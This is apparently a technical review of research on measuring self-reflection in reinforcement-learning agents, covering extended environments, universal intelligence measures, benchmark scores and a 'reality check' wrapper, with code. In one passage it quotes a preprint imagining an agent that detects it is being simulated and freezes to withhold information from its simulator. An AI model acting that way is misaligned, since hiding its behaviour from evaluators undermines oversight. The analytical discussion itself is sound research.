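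In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains either $10 or nothing. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. If the agent's policy takes one box with probability p, the predictor predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). This probability equals p at α = 1 and is 0.5 for every policy at α = 0.5.

The expected reward is 10 times that probability, plus 1 − p for the transparent box. Each increase in p therefore changes the reward in proportion to 20α − 11, which is zero at α = 0.55. The two fixed policies compare as follows:

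| Predictor's accuracy | Always one box | Always two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

Aryal and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 episodes and found that their agent consistently chose the better policy on each side of the threshold and earned the corresponding reward. They say the same approach also gives optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus, its lopsided version and a coordination game, some of which call for random policies.

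The agent's programmers gave it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, as Aryal and colleagues say themselves. The experiment compares the agent with the calculated optimum, not with another learner. The abstract's claim that the agent outperforms classical decision theories rests on an argument that someone following causal decision theory would take both boxes. Someone following evidential decision theory would take one box, as the agent does, though Aryal and colleagues object to the theory's reasons for that choice.

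The worst-case rule does not seem to explain the result either. When an agent knows its environment exactly, it has only one possibility to consider, so the rule reduces to maximising expected reward. This agent differs from a Q-learner in that it includes the predictor's response when it computes the reward of each policy. An ordinary expected-reward maximiser that did the same would make the same choices.

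The worst-case rule does matter in their other experiments, where the rewards depend on the agent's actions, not its policy. In one, the agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change these probabilities on every turn. The agent always pulls the second arm, because its probability of paying is never below 0.4, even if the first has been paying better.

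In another experiment, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a reward more often. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the expected shortfall in reward compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
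|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always take the action that looks best. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the large losses of a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations, but its caution loses it a lot of reward when most worlds are safe.

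The implementation handles only stateless problems with a finite number of outcomes, in which the agent faces the same choice every turn. Aryal and colleagues leave decisions over several steps, large sets of hypotheses and neural networks for future work. Tempting Button has two kinds of room, so the implementation can't handle it unless a programmer restates it as a single choice of p with a reward of 0.5 − p. Given that formula, the agent would choose p = 0 immediately, whereas the standard learners of 2021 had to work from the rewards alone.

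## Combining many environments into one score

An agent that never pushes a button gets the highest possible average in Tempting Button, even if it avoids buttons only because of an accident in its starting settings. A score averaged over many environments should depend less on such accidents, but someone has to decide which environments to include and how much each one counts. In their 2021 preprint, Alexander and colleagues gave 25 environments equal weight. In the journal version, they adapted Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence to define a weighted sum over infinitely many environments.

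### A sum over every environment

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* starts from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they add up the agent's results in every computable environment and give simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over the environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about 0.001. A reward in it counts as much as the same reward in 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs.

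Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, so the sum has to favour some over others. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if the rule is to add 2, but a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next. On intelligence tests, only 10 is marked correct, and the weights are meant to reward agents that likewise choose the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

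The weights depend on an environment's complexity rather than its difficulty. An environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is easy, even if its program is long.

Legg and Hutter also require that the total reward in an environment never exceed 1. They prefer this to a fixed discount factor because a factor of 0.95 gives an agent little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead than that.

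They argue informally that a simple learner with a table of past rewards would score higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well but can do nothing else, and chess is one environment with a small weight. The simple learner can pick up easy patterns in a great many environments.

### The extended version

In the journal version, Alexander and colleagues keep this formula but sum over extended environments. K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the next percept from the agent's program and the history. They call the result universal self-reflection intelligence and write it Υ_ext.

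The sum includes only "well-behaved" extended environments, meaning those in which every computable agent's rewards add up to a definite total between −1 and 1. The weights add up to at most 1, because the definition uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. Every agent's score therefore lies between −1 and 1.

IgnoreRewards isn't well-behaved as it stands, because an agent that gets +1 on every turn has no finite total. Alexander and colleagues say that discounting would fix this. For example, successive rewards could count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. An agent that always ignores rewards would then total 1. The small learner from the earlier examples, which gets +1, −1, +1, −1 and then +1 forever, would total 0.375. With much slower discounting, its two early mistakes would hardly matter and its total would be close to 1. Each way of discounting produces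 a different environment, and the sum includes all the computable ones.

Since every ordinary environment also counts as an extended one, an agent can raise its score by getting better at ordinary tasks. According to the 2021 preprint, such a measure apparently captures both intelligence and self-reflection. The formula doesn't separate the two, and ordinary environments may account for most of the total if their programs tend to be shorter.

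### Why nobody can compute the score

Finding a 500-bit program for the environment shows that K(μ) is at most 500, but showing that it is exactly 500 requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs may run for a very long time without producing a percept, and no general method can determine whether they ever will. It is also hard to check that an environment is well-behaved, because the condition covers every computable agent.

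Legg and Hutter accept this because they are defining intelligence, not proposing a practical test. They compare their definition to that of a random sequence as one with no regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a limited set of tests. But if those tests were the definition, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern. Similarly, if a fixed set of environments defined intelligence, a programmer could write an agent just for them.

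Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", meaning a program can approach the true value but may never reach it. Alexander and colleagues say the same technique could approximate their extended measure, but they don't attempt it.

### How the choice of machine can reverse a ranking

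The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the formal definitions use a reference machine, a universal computer that reads programs in a particular way. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits for every environment, because a translator of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs. Legg and Hutter therefore describe K as nearly independent of the machine.

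The measure weights each environment by 2^−K, where K is its complexity in bits. Ten extra bits therefore divide an environment's weight by 1,024, even if its complexity is already a million bits.

Suppose we compare Deep Blue with the simple learner in two environments. One is a game of chess that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The other is a lever game that gives a reward of 1 to an agent that soon learns which of two levers to pull. Assume that Deep Blue gets 1 at chess and 0 in the lever game, and that the learner gets the reverse.

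We can modify any reference machine so that the one-bit program "0" runs the chess game. Every original program still works but needs ten extra bits in front of it, a 1 followed by nine 0s. Chess then has a weight of 0.5, and all the other environments together have a weight of at most 0.001. A "lever machine" can do the same for the lever game.

| Reference machine | Deep Blue's score | Simple learner's score |
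|---|---|---|
| Chess machine | 0.5 to 0.501 | 0 to 0.001 |
| Lever machine | 0 to 0.001 | 0.5 to 0.501 |

Both machines can run every program, and the agents are the same in both rows. Changing only the machine reverses the agents' ranking.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that this can happen to any agent. They use an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, and any other leads to "hell", where it is 0 forever. They discount the rewards and scale the total to lie between 0 and 1. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001.

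They apply this to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the machine for which it was defined. To make AIXI fail, they choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell. They also show that for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some machine gives that policy almost the highest possible score.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contrasts this with predicting a sequence of bits, where changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions, however long the sequence is. An agent that has gone to hell can't recover from its mistake the way a predictor can.

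Alexander and colleagues use this freedom to prove that Υ_ext can give different scores to two traditionally equivalent agents. They choose a machine that gives almost all the weight to the environment that rewards action a on an impossible history. A machine that favoured an environment rewarding action b there would reverse the ranking. Alexander and colleagues call the machine in their proof unreasonable.

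Nobody has managed to define a natural machine, so insisting on one doesn't solve the problem. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to weight universal machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but he found that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard machine would still leave someone to choose the standard.

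Alexander had raised a related problem in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). He says that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with 100 bits or fewer. The exact cutoff depends on the machine, but because the weights have a finite sum, there must be some complexity beyond which all the remaining environments together hardly affect the score.

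### A battery of 25 environments

The 2021 preprint avoids these problems by not measuring complexity. Alexander and colleagues give each of their 25 environments a weight of 1/25 and every other environment a weight of 0. They call this a rough first-order approximation to an ideal measure. They say a better one would include environments of several levels of complexity and weight them accordingly, but that measuring complexity is "hard and subjective".

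Concentrating the weight on a few environments also keeps the no-free-lunch theorems from applying. If every possible pattern of rewards were equally likely, past rewards would carry no information about future ones, and no agent could do better than another on average. Here only 25 environments count toward the score, and most have patterns an agent can learn.

Alexander and colleagues compare their selection of environments with the Atari benchmark, a standard set of video games for testing learning agents. Those games were included because companies had made and sold them for the Atari 2600, not because they suited a theory of intelligence. This is a fair point about benchmarks in general, but researchers usually present an Atari score only as a measure of skill at Atari games. Alexander and colleagues present their average as an estimate of self-reflection, and that claim depends more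 on the selection being representative.

Each agent runs for 100,000 turns in every environment and another 100,000 in its "opposite" environment, which multiplies all the rewards by −1. Repeating this with five random seeds brings the total to 25 million turns per agent. Every reward is 1, 0 or −1, so the final average lies between −1 and 1.

### What the opposite environments cancel

An agent that always takes action 0 gets +1 on every turn of IgnoreRewards and −1 on every turn of the opposite environment, so its average for the pair is 0. The same holds for any agent that ignores its observations and rewards, because it loses in one environment whatever it gains in the other.

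The gains and losses cancel exactly only if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. An agent that chose its actions using new random numbers each time would act differently in the two runs, so its gains and losses would cancel only approximately. Alexander and colleagues therefore guarantee a score of 0 only for semi-deterministic agents.

A learner responds to its rewards, so its mistakes may not cancel out. In Tempting Button, a learner that credits each action with the reward that follows it ends up pushing every button and averages about −0.5.

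In the opposite environment, an agent loses a point for pushing a button and gains one for leaving it alone, so the same learner stops pushing. But in the empty rooms, an agent now gets +1 if it would have pushed and −1 if it wouldn't have. The learner's average is again 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5.

| Agent | Tempting Button | Opposite | Average of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pushes | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
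| Never pushes | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Learns from the reward after each action | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Tries whole policies and keeps the better one | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

These figures exclude the turns the agents spend learning. The agent that never pushes does as well in Tempting Button as the one that compares whole policies, but their scores differ in the opposite environment. The opposite environment also shows that the learner's low score comes from a consistent error, not bad luck. No agent can average more than 0.5 on this pair, so the highest possible score on the whole battery is below 1.

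### The scores, and why the simplest learner won

The unmodified agents in the preprint scored as follows:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple | 0.757 |
| A2C | 0.615 |
| Q-learner | 0.540 |
| DQN | 0.517 |
| PPO | 0.070 |
| Random | 0 |
| Constant (always the same action) | 0 |

If no turn had given a reward of 0, Simple's score would mean that it got +1 on about 88% of turns and −1 on the rest. The figure would be 81% for A2C and 53% for PPO. The standard errors are all below 0.01, so the choice of random seeds doesn't explain the gaps.

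Simple takes the first available action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation, or action 0 if there is no such action. It has no neural network and keeps no averages.

In IgnoreRewards, for example, the agent has to match the actions of a copy of itself that has never received a reward. Simple starts with action 0. The copy has never been punished, so it also takes action 0. The actions match, Simple gets +1, and this repeats forever.

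In the opposite environment, the same match brings −1 on turn 1. Simple switches to action 1, but the copy, which still trains on rewards of 0, stays with action 0. From then on the two actions differ, which this environment rewards, so Simple averages almost exactly 1 on the pair. The small learner from the earlier examples averages about 0, because in the opposite environment it keeps matching its copy and gets −1 on every turn.

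Simple's rule doesn't refer to what Simple would do in another situation. Simple does well on this pair because it switches after a single punishment and then never experiments again. Like the other learners, it does badly on Tempting Button, because it keeps pushing as long as it isn't punished. Assuming all buttons look the same to it, it averages about −0.5 on that pair.

Alexander and colleagues explain Simple's success by the "lack of sophistication" of their environments, and say it isn't surprising in a library they hadn't tried to optimise. Their explanation is plausible, because Simple would do badly in some quite ordinary environments. Suppose action 0 gives a reward of −1 on 90% of turns and +1 on the rest, and action 1 does the reverse. Simple soon gets a punishment for each action, returns to action 0 permanently, and averages −0.8. A standard learner would find that action 1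 is better.

The preprint also warns against using the table to conclude, for example, that A2C is more self-reflective than DQN. "A2C" refers to a whole family of agents with different settings, and the experiment tested one member of it. The authors left nearly all the settings of the three neural-network agents at their defaults. They think the differences between A2C, DQN and PPO probably show how well those defaults suit the library.

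One setting can limit an agent's score. The Q-learner seems to act at random on 10% of turns. In an environment with two actions, where one always gives a reward of +1 and the other −1, its average reward therefore can't exceed 0.9, however much it learns. Simple would average almost 1 there.

The choice of environments also affects the score. An agent that raised its average on the Tempting Button pair from −0.5 to +0.5 would gain 0.04 overall, which is more than the gap between the Q-learner's and DQN's overall scores. Replacing two pairs, as happened with Reverse History and Déjà Vu, could change a score by as much as 0.16.

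### Adding a second joystick

As a remedy, the January 2022 version proposes combining extended environments with established tasks. Alexander and colleagues suggest giving the agent two Atari joysticks that have exactly the same effect on the game, and penalizing it if, for example, it uses a different joystick than it would have used if all its rewards had been zero.

The journal version no longer reports the battery's overall scores. In it, Alexander and colleagues say their example environments are far too simplistic to be good practical benchmarks, since an obviously unintelligent agent can do well in them by "dumb luck". They then give a general definition of the combination for tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement learning environments.

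One of these tasks is CartPole, in which the player moves a cart left or right to balance a pole and gets +1 on each turn. Combined with IgnoreRewards, it becomes a game with two joysticks, say red and blue. Each action has two parts, a direction and a joystick. This is a condensed version of the code for one turn, with some names changed and without the part that starts a new game when the pole falls:

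```python
def step(self, action):
    direction, joystick = action
    cart, reward = self.game.step(direction)
    copy_direction, copy_joystick = self.copy.act(self.last_cart)
    if copy_joystick != joystick:
        reward = min(reward - 1, -1)
    self.copy.train(self.last_cart, action, 0, cart)
    self.last_cart = cart
    return reward, cart
```

Suppose the pole is leaning left and the agent pushes the red joystick to the left. The pole stays up, and CartPole gives a reward of +1. The environment then runs the copy to find what it would do in the same position. The copy has trained on the same turns as the agent, but with every reward set to 0, and it would push the blue joystick to the right. The environment compares only the joysticks, and they don't match, so the reward becomes the smaller of 1 − 1 = 0 and −1, which is −1. If the copy had pushed the red joystick to the right,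 the agent would have kept its +1.

Finally, the copy trains on what the agent actually did, a push to the left on the red joystick, with a reward of 0. As in the original IgnoreRewards, this can give the copy an impossible history.

The size of the penalty depends on the game. In CartPole, a mismatch lowers the reward by 2 points, from +1 to −1. In a game with an occasional reward of 100, a mismatch would lower the reward by 101 points on the winning turn, but by only 1 on a turn with no reward. A match adds nothing to the game's own reward.

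An extended environment fits this scheme only if it does nothing at the start except make a single copy of the agent, determines the reward before it trains the copy, and uses only rewards of 1, 0 and −1. IgnoreRewards meets these conditions, but Crying Baby doesn't, because it also sets up a food supply at the start.

Simple would play this game badly. The observations describe the exact state of the cart and pole, which hardly ever repeats. Simple would therefore nearly always find that no action had brought a punishment in the current state, and would take the first action on its list. It would keep pushing the same joystick in the same direction until the pole fell. Its copy would do the same, so Simple would hardly ever get a penalty.

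The average reward per turn, which the battery uses, would not show this failure. CartPole gives +1 every turn, even to a player who keeps dropping the pole, so Simple's average would still be close to 1. Alexander and colleagues instead plot the reward per game, which is low if the games are short. They ran DQN and PPO, with and without the reality check, for 10,000 games on each of two such combinations.

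They say that mastering a combined game would apparently take both the skill to play the original and the self-reflection to avoid the penalties. The claim about skill seems right, but a player that balances the pole well and is programmed to always use the red joystick would avoid every penalty without any self-reflection. The battery's opposite environments would catch a fixed habit like this, but the journal version doesn't use them for the combined games.

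### Later use of the library

The library has been public since 2021, but other researchers seem to have made little use of it. The closest follow-up work is Alexander's own, in *Extended subdomains* and his paper with Pedersen on pseudo-visibility. Neither reports new scores on the 25 environments.

No other group appears to have published scores on the battery or a larger version of it, so the 2021 results still lack an independent check.

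## Whether a higher score shows more self-reflection

These scores are of interest only if they track self-reflection. Alexander and colleagues assume that doing well usually requires attention to whatever an environment's outputs depend on, and conclude that a high average score across many extended environments requires self-reflection. They call this conclusion their "conviction" in the first preprint, and it is their basis for using a battery of environments to estimate self-reflection.

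### What the argument would support

If self-reflection is necessary for a high average score, then an agent with a high average must reflect on itself at least a little. But a higher average doesn't necessarily show more self-reflection. Similarly, people need to be able to see to pass a driving test, but one driver can score higher than another without having better eyesight.

Self-reflection may also not be enough for a high average score. An agent could work out exactly what it would do in another situation and still fail to use that knowledge to get reward. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks self-reflection.

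Whether an agent is self-reflective depends on how its program arrives at an action, but the formal framework treats an agent as only its policy, so two programs with the same policy get the same score. For histories up to any fixed length, a programmer could in principle write all of a self-reflective agent's actions into a table. A program that only looked up actions in the table would get the same score without any self-reflection. The table would be far too large to build, so the argument that a higher score shows more self-reflection is best read as a claim about agents that people could actually make.

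### Success by trial and error

The argument's premise is its weakest part, as the word "usually" suggests. Standard agents learned to take one box in the repeated Newcomb's problem just by comparing two rewards, and Alexander and colleagues remark that the problem's "subtle nuances" were lost on these agents. Aryal and colleagues' agent also takes one box when the predictor is accurate enough, but it does so by calculating how the predictor will respond to each policy. A score based on these choices would not show whether an agent made a calculation about its own policy or learned a habit by trial and error.

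Simple's result is harder to reconcile with the argument that high scores require self-reflection, because this agent came top of the battery just by avoiding punished actions. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the environments. That explanation defends the argument, since a richer set might still require self-reflection, but it also means that a high average on these 25 environments does not require it.

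Trial and error seems to work when the copy's action either follows the agent's real action or stays the same. In the Newcomb program, the copy's action follows the real one. In IgnoreRewards, Simple's copy always takes action 0, so Simple faces a fixed rule. Tempting Button is hard for standard learners because the copy's action affects the reward on turns when the agent's own action doesn't. This suggests that making the copy's actions constant can raise an agent's score without improving its learning.

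### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues propose a modification of this kind, called the reality check. It turns any deterministic agent π into a new agent, π_RC:

π_RC(x₁y₁…xₙ) = π(x₁y₁…xₙ) if the history is possible for π_RC

π_RC(x₁y₁…xₙ) = π(x₁) otherwise

The new agent checks whether it would have taken each action recorded in its history. If so, it acts as π would; otherwise it "freezes", repeating its first action from then on. The definition refers to π_RC on both sides, but it isn't circular because checking a history only requires the agent's actions on shorter ones.

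Alexander and colleagues also considered freezing on an action that the programmer chooses in advance, but preferred the agent's own first action because the available actions differ between environments.

Their library applies the check to an agent class. They describe the method in words, and one could write it like this:

```python
def reality_check(AgentClass):
    class Checked:
        def __init__(self):
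            self.inner = AgentClass()
            self.first = None
            self.frozen = False

        def act(self, obs):
            return self.first if self.frozen else self.inner.act(obs)

        def train(self, obs, action, reward, next_obs):
            if self.frozen:
                return                      # ignore further training
            expected = self.inner.act(obs)
            if self.first is None:
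                self.first = expected
            if action == expected:
                self.inner.train(obs, action, reward, next_obs)
            else:
                self.frozen = True          # "I would not have done that"
    return Checked
```

The check costs little, because the program compares each action once, when it trains on it.

### Why the true agent never freezes

Alexander and colleagues prove that the reality check changes nothing on histories that really occur, and nothing at all in ordinary environments.

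To see why, take an impossible history in which π would have taken the first two actions but not the third. Before the third action, the history is still possible, so π_RC acts as π does and wouldn't have taken the third action either. The same reasoning applies whichever action is the first that π wouldn't have taken, so the same histories are impossible for both π and π_RC. The two policies act alike on all other histories by definition.

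A real history is always possible, because the agent itself took the actions in it. The true agent therefore never freezes and always does what π would do with the same history. This makes the two agents traditionally equivalent, so they behave the same in every ordinary environment. Applying the reality check a second time has no further effect.

In an extended environment, the two agents can still get different rewards, because the environment may run their copies on impossible histories. Those rewards can lead the true agents to learn different things, but every difference between the two runs starts with a difference in how the copies act.

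This also shows that the reality check can't help when an environment changes only the latest observation, because every action in the altered history is real and the copy doesn't freeze. Tempting Button works this way, and so does the Newcomb program, whose copy trains on exactly what happened. The same holds for deterministic agents in the environments that Bell and colleagues study. An agent that pushes every button will still do so after the reality check is added. Yet the paper that introduced Tempting Button gives "What would I do if there was a button here?" as an example of an introspective question. Its journal version lists expected gains in IgnoreRewards, Reverse History and the learning-rate test, and doesn't mention Tempting Button.

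The guarantee depends on semi-determinism. Suppose an agent picks one of two actions at random on 20% of turns and draws new random numbers on every call. When the program repeats the call to check a real action, it gets a different answer 18% of the time, so the true agent would freeze after five or six turns on average.

### How a frozen copy makes the task easier

The effect is easiest to see with a slower version of the small learner. Its estimates for both actions start at 0.5. After each action, it moves that action's estimate halfway towards the reward it received. It takes the action with the higher estimate, or action 0 if the estimates are equal.

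In IgnoreRewards, the environment's copy of the agent trains only on rewards of 0. Each time the agent takes an action, the copy's estimate for that action halves, so the copy prefers whichever action the agent has taken less often. If the agent keeps taking the same action, that action soon becomes the wrong one.

| Turn | Agent | Copy | Reward | Agent with check | Copy with check | Reward with check |
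|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Without the reality check, the agent falls into a cycle of three rewards and two penalties, which in exact arithmetic repeats forever and averages 0.2 per turn. With the check, the copy detects on turn 2 that the recorded action is 0, when it would have taken 1. The copy then always takes action 0, and the agent gets +1 on every turn from turn 4 onward.

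Alexander and colleagues give the general argument for a deterministic Q-learner. Its rewards eventually lead it to take an action that it wouldn't have taken if they had all been 0. From the next turn on, the altered history contains that action and is therefore impossible. The copy then freezes, and the environment's rule reduces to "reward action y₁ and punish all other actions", where y₁ is the agent's first action. A Q-learner learns this rule easily.

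The benefit of freezing depends on the agent's starting values. If all of a Q-learner's estimates start at 0, its copy's estimates stay at 0, because the copy only trains on rewards of 0. Apart from exploration, the copy then repeats one action anyway, so freezing adds little.

The copy must also disagree with the agent at least once before it freezes. The original small learner always matches its copy in the opposite of IgnoreRewards, so the copy's history never becomes impossible and the reality check makes no difference.

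### The measured gains

In 2021, Alexander and colleagues ran every agent on the battery with and without the reality check.

| Agent | Original score | With reality check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 | +0.264 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 | +0.090 |
| Q-learner | 0.540 | 0.572 | +0.033 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 | +0.022 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 | −0.042 |

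All four standard learners improved. The evidence is weakest for A2C, whose gain is about three times its standard error, with only five random seeds. Because the score is an average over 25 pairs of environments, a gain of 0.022 could come from a rise of 0.56 on a single pair. PPO's gain requires a total rise of about 6.6 across the pairs, so at least four pairs must have contributed.

Some freezes may not have been caused by impossible histories. Because of the apparent mistake in the Crying Baby code, a baby with the reality check would compare its latest action with what it would have done after the wrong observation. It could then freeze because of an action it really took.

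Alexander and colleagues had predicted an improvement for most "good classic agents", meaning agents designed to perform well in ordinary environments, with no attempt to prepare them for extended ones. They exclude Simple from this group and attribute its lower score to its inability to learn much, so it can't benefit from a more predictable environment.

Freezing can also harm such an agent. In the opposite of LimitedMemory with a memory of two turns, the agent gets −1 for matching a copy that has seen only the last two turns. Simple soon gets a punishment for each action and returns to action 0 permanently. Its ordinary copy keeps forgetting the punishments, so their actions often differ, and Simple's rewards settle into a cycle of +1, +1 and −1. With the reality check, the copy sees itself repeating an action that was just punished, which it would never do, so it freezes on action 0 and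 Simple gets −1 on every turn. A learner would respond by switching to action 1.

In the journal version, Alexander and colleagues ran 10,000 games of CartPole combined with IgnoreRewards and another 10,000 combined with the learning-rate test, repeating each with ten random seeds. They report that the reality check significantly improved both DQN and PPO in both combinations. They show the results only as curves, so the size of the gains is hard to state precisely.

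A frozen copy repeats its first action, including the choice of joystick, so the agent can avoid every further penalty by always using the joystick it used first. It can still push that joystick in either direction to balance the pole, so the combined game then becomes ordinary CartPole with one joystick banned.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works in a game that takes some skill. It is weak evidence about the average over all extended environments, because both combinations use tests that Alexander and colleagues expected the reality check to help with.

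### Self-reflection or silence

According to Alexander and colleagues, looking back on a history and checking that one would have acted that way is "an inherently self-reflective process". To do it perfectly, they say, the agent would have to take its earlier self's perspective. On this reading, the reality check raises the score by adding self-reflection.

In the first preprint, Alexander and colleagues also imagine the agent concluding that it must be a simulation and freezing "to avoid giving information to whoever is simulating it". They dropped this remark from the January 2022 version, and in the journal version the imagined agent concludes only that its history "is clearly not reality". The remark still fits the mechanism well, because the environment runs the copy to determine what the agent would do, and a frozen copy responds the same way whatever else is in its history.

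One can separate the two readings by keeping the check and varying what the agent does when it fails. Suppose the slower learner from the table performs every check but then ignores the result. Its policy is the same as the original learner's, so it gets the same rewards in every environment that doesn't inspect how its program runs. Or suppose that it responds to a failed check with an unpredictable choice between the two actions. The calculated long-run averages in IgnoreRewards are:

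| Response to a failed check | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0.2 |
| Repeat the first action | nearly 1 |
| Choose unpredictably | about 0 |

All three agents examine their past actions in the same way, yet their scores range from the lowest to nearly the highest expected of a learner here. The gain comes from the freezing, and the check matters only because it determines when the copy freezes.

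The check also never changes what the true agent does with a given history, because a real history always passes. The learner inside the wrapper doesn't receive the check's result, so it has no more information about itself than before. The modified program does consider its own hypothetical behaviour, but this changes its actions only in situations that can't occur.

Committing oneself to a convenient response in hypothetical situations seems to be a real skill, and one that Tempting Button rewards. But here the programmer made the commitment for the agent, and it is the same in every environment.

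The wrapper that Alexander and Pedersen designed for pseudo-visible players is closer to the ordinary idea of self-reflection. The agent sees what it would have done without the player and can use this in real situations, and its hypothetical behaviour remains as varied as before. They describe the self-reflection as "prosthetically built into" the agent. Comparing the two modifications on the same tests would be informative.

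Alexander and Pedersen also explain that a general theorem about such improvements is hard to state because the original agent might already engage in the relevant self-reflection, in which case the wrapper might add nothing. The journal version's conjecture about the reality check has a similar exception for agents that are already self-reflective. Without an independent way to identify those agents, it is hard to say what result would count against the conjecture.

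### Are environments that punish freezing contrived?

Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that one could write environments in which the reality check lowers an agent's score. In their example, the environment runs a copy of the agent on impossible histories and punishes the agent if the copy seems to freeze. They call this "highly contrived" and conjecture that environments where the reality check hurts are, on average, more contrived than those where it helps. If so, a suitable weighting would give the environments where it hurts less influence.

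In the journal version, Alexander and colleagues divide all well-behaved extended environments into those where the modified agent does better than the original, those where it does worse, and those where the two do equally well. The two do equally well in every ordinary environment and in those that change only the latest observation. The comparison therefore depends on which of the remaining environments have the most weight, and the reference machine determines those weights. They accept that one could construct reference machines that favour either agent.

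They defend the reality check by arguing that the environments where it helps seem natural "in some subjective sense", while they know of no natural-seeming environments where it would generally hurt. Program length is supposed to stand in for naturalness, but this works only if the reference machine is itself natural. They add that nobody knows what it means for a reference machine to be natural, and cite Leike and Hutter, who describe Legg and Hutter's measure as "entirely subjective".

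Legg and Hutter offer some reassurance in *Universal Intelligence*, where they say that natural choices of machine made little difference to the ranking of the simple agents they compared. But those agents differ in ordinary environments, where an agent and its reality check behave identically. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander himself doubted that anyone would prove interesting general properties of Legg and Hutter's measure. He expected any such property to be weak or to depend on the specific choices in the measure's definition. A proof that the reality check raises the extended measure would face the same difficulty.

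A better reason to set aside the environment that punishes freezing is that its opposite rewards freezing, and the two cancel if they have the same weight. The benefit of a predictable copy is more robust, because once the copy has frozen, a learner can find the right action whether the environment rewards or punishes matching.

But it isn't hard to write an environment where the harm is just as robust. In this one, the agent has to guess a coin toss, and a copy that has seen the answer gives it a hint:

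```python
import random

class Hint:
    def __init__(self, AgentClass):
        self.AgentClass = AgentClass

    def start(self):
        self.answer = random.choice([0, 1])
        adviser = self.AgentClass()           # a fresh copy
        adviser.train(0, self.answer, 1, 0)   # it sees the answer rewarded
        return adviser.act(0)                 # its action is the hint

    def step(self, action):
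        reward = 1 if action == self.answer else -1
        return reward, self.start()
```

One version of the small learner keeps separate values for each observation. Its copy learns from the single example and repeats the rewarded action, so the hint is always right. The true agent soon learns to follow the hint and averages nearly 1. In the opposite environment, it learns to go against the hint and also averages nearly 1.

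With the reality check, the copy's first action is 0. If the answer is 1, the example shows an action that the copy wouldn't have taken, so the copy freezes on 0. If the answer is 0, the copy also takes action 0. The hint is therefore always 0 and contains no information about the coin, and the agent averages 0 in both environments.

This environment tests whether the agent can learn from an example it didn't produce itself, which Q-learners normally can. It doesn't check for freezing. Its program is about as short as the one for IgnoreRewards, so program length gives little reason to consider it more contrived. An evaluator who gave it and its opposite enough weight would conclude that the reality check makes this learner less self-reflective.

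## Running language models on altered inputs

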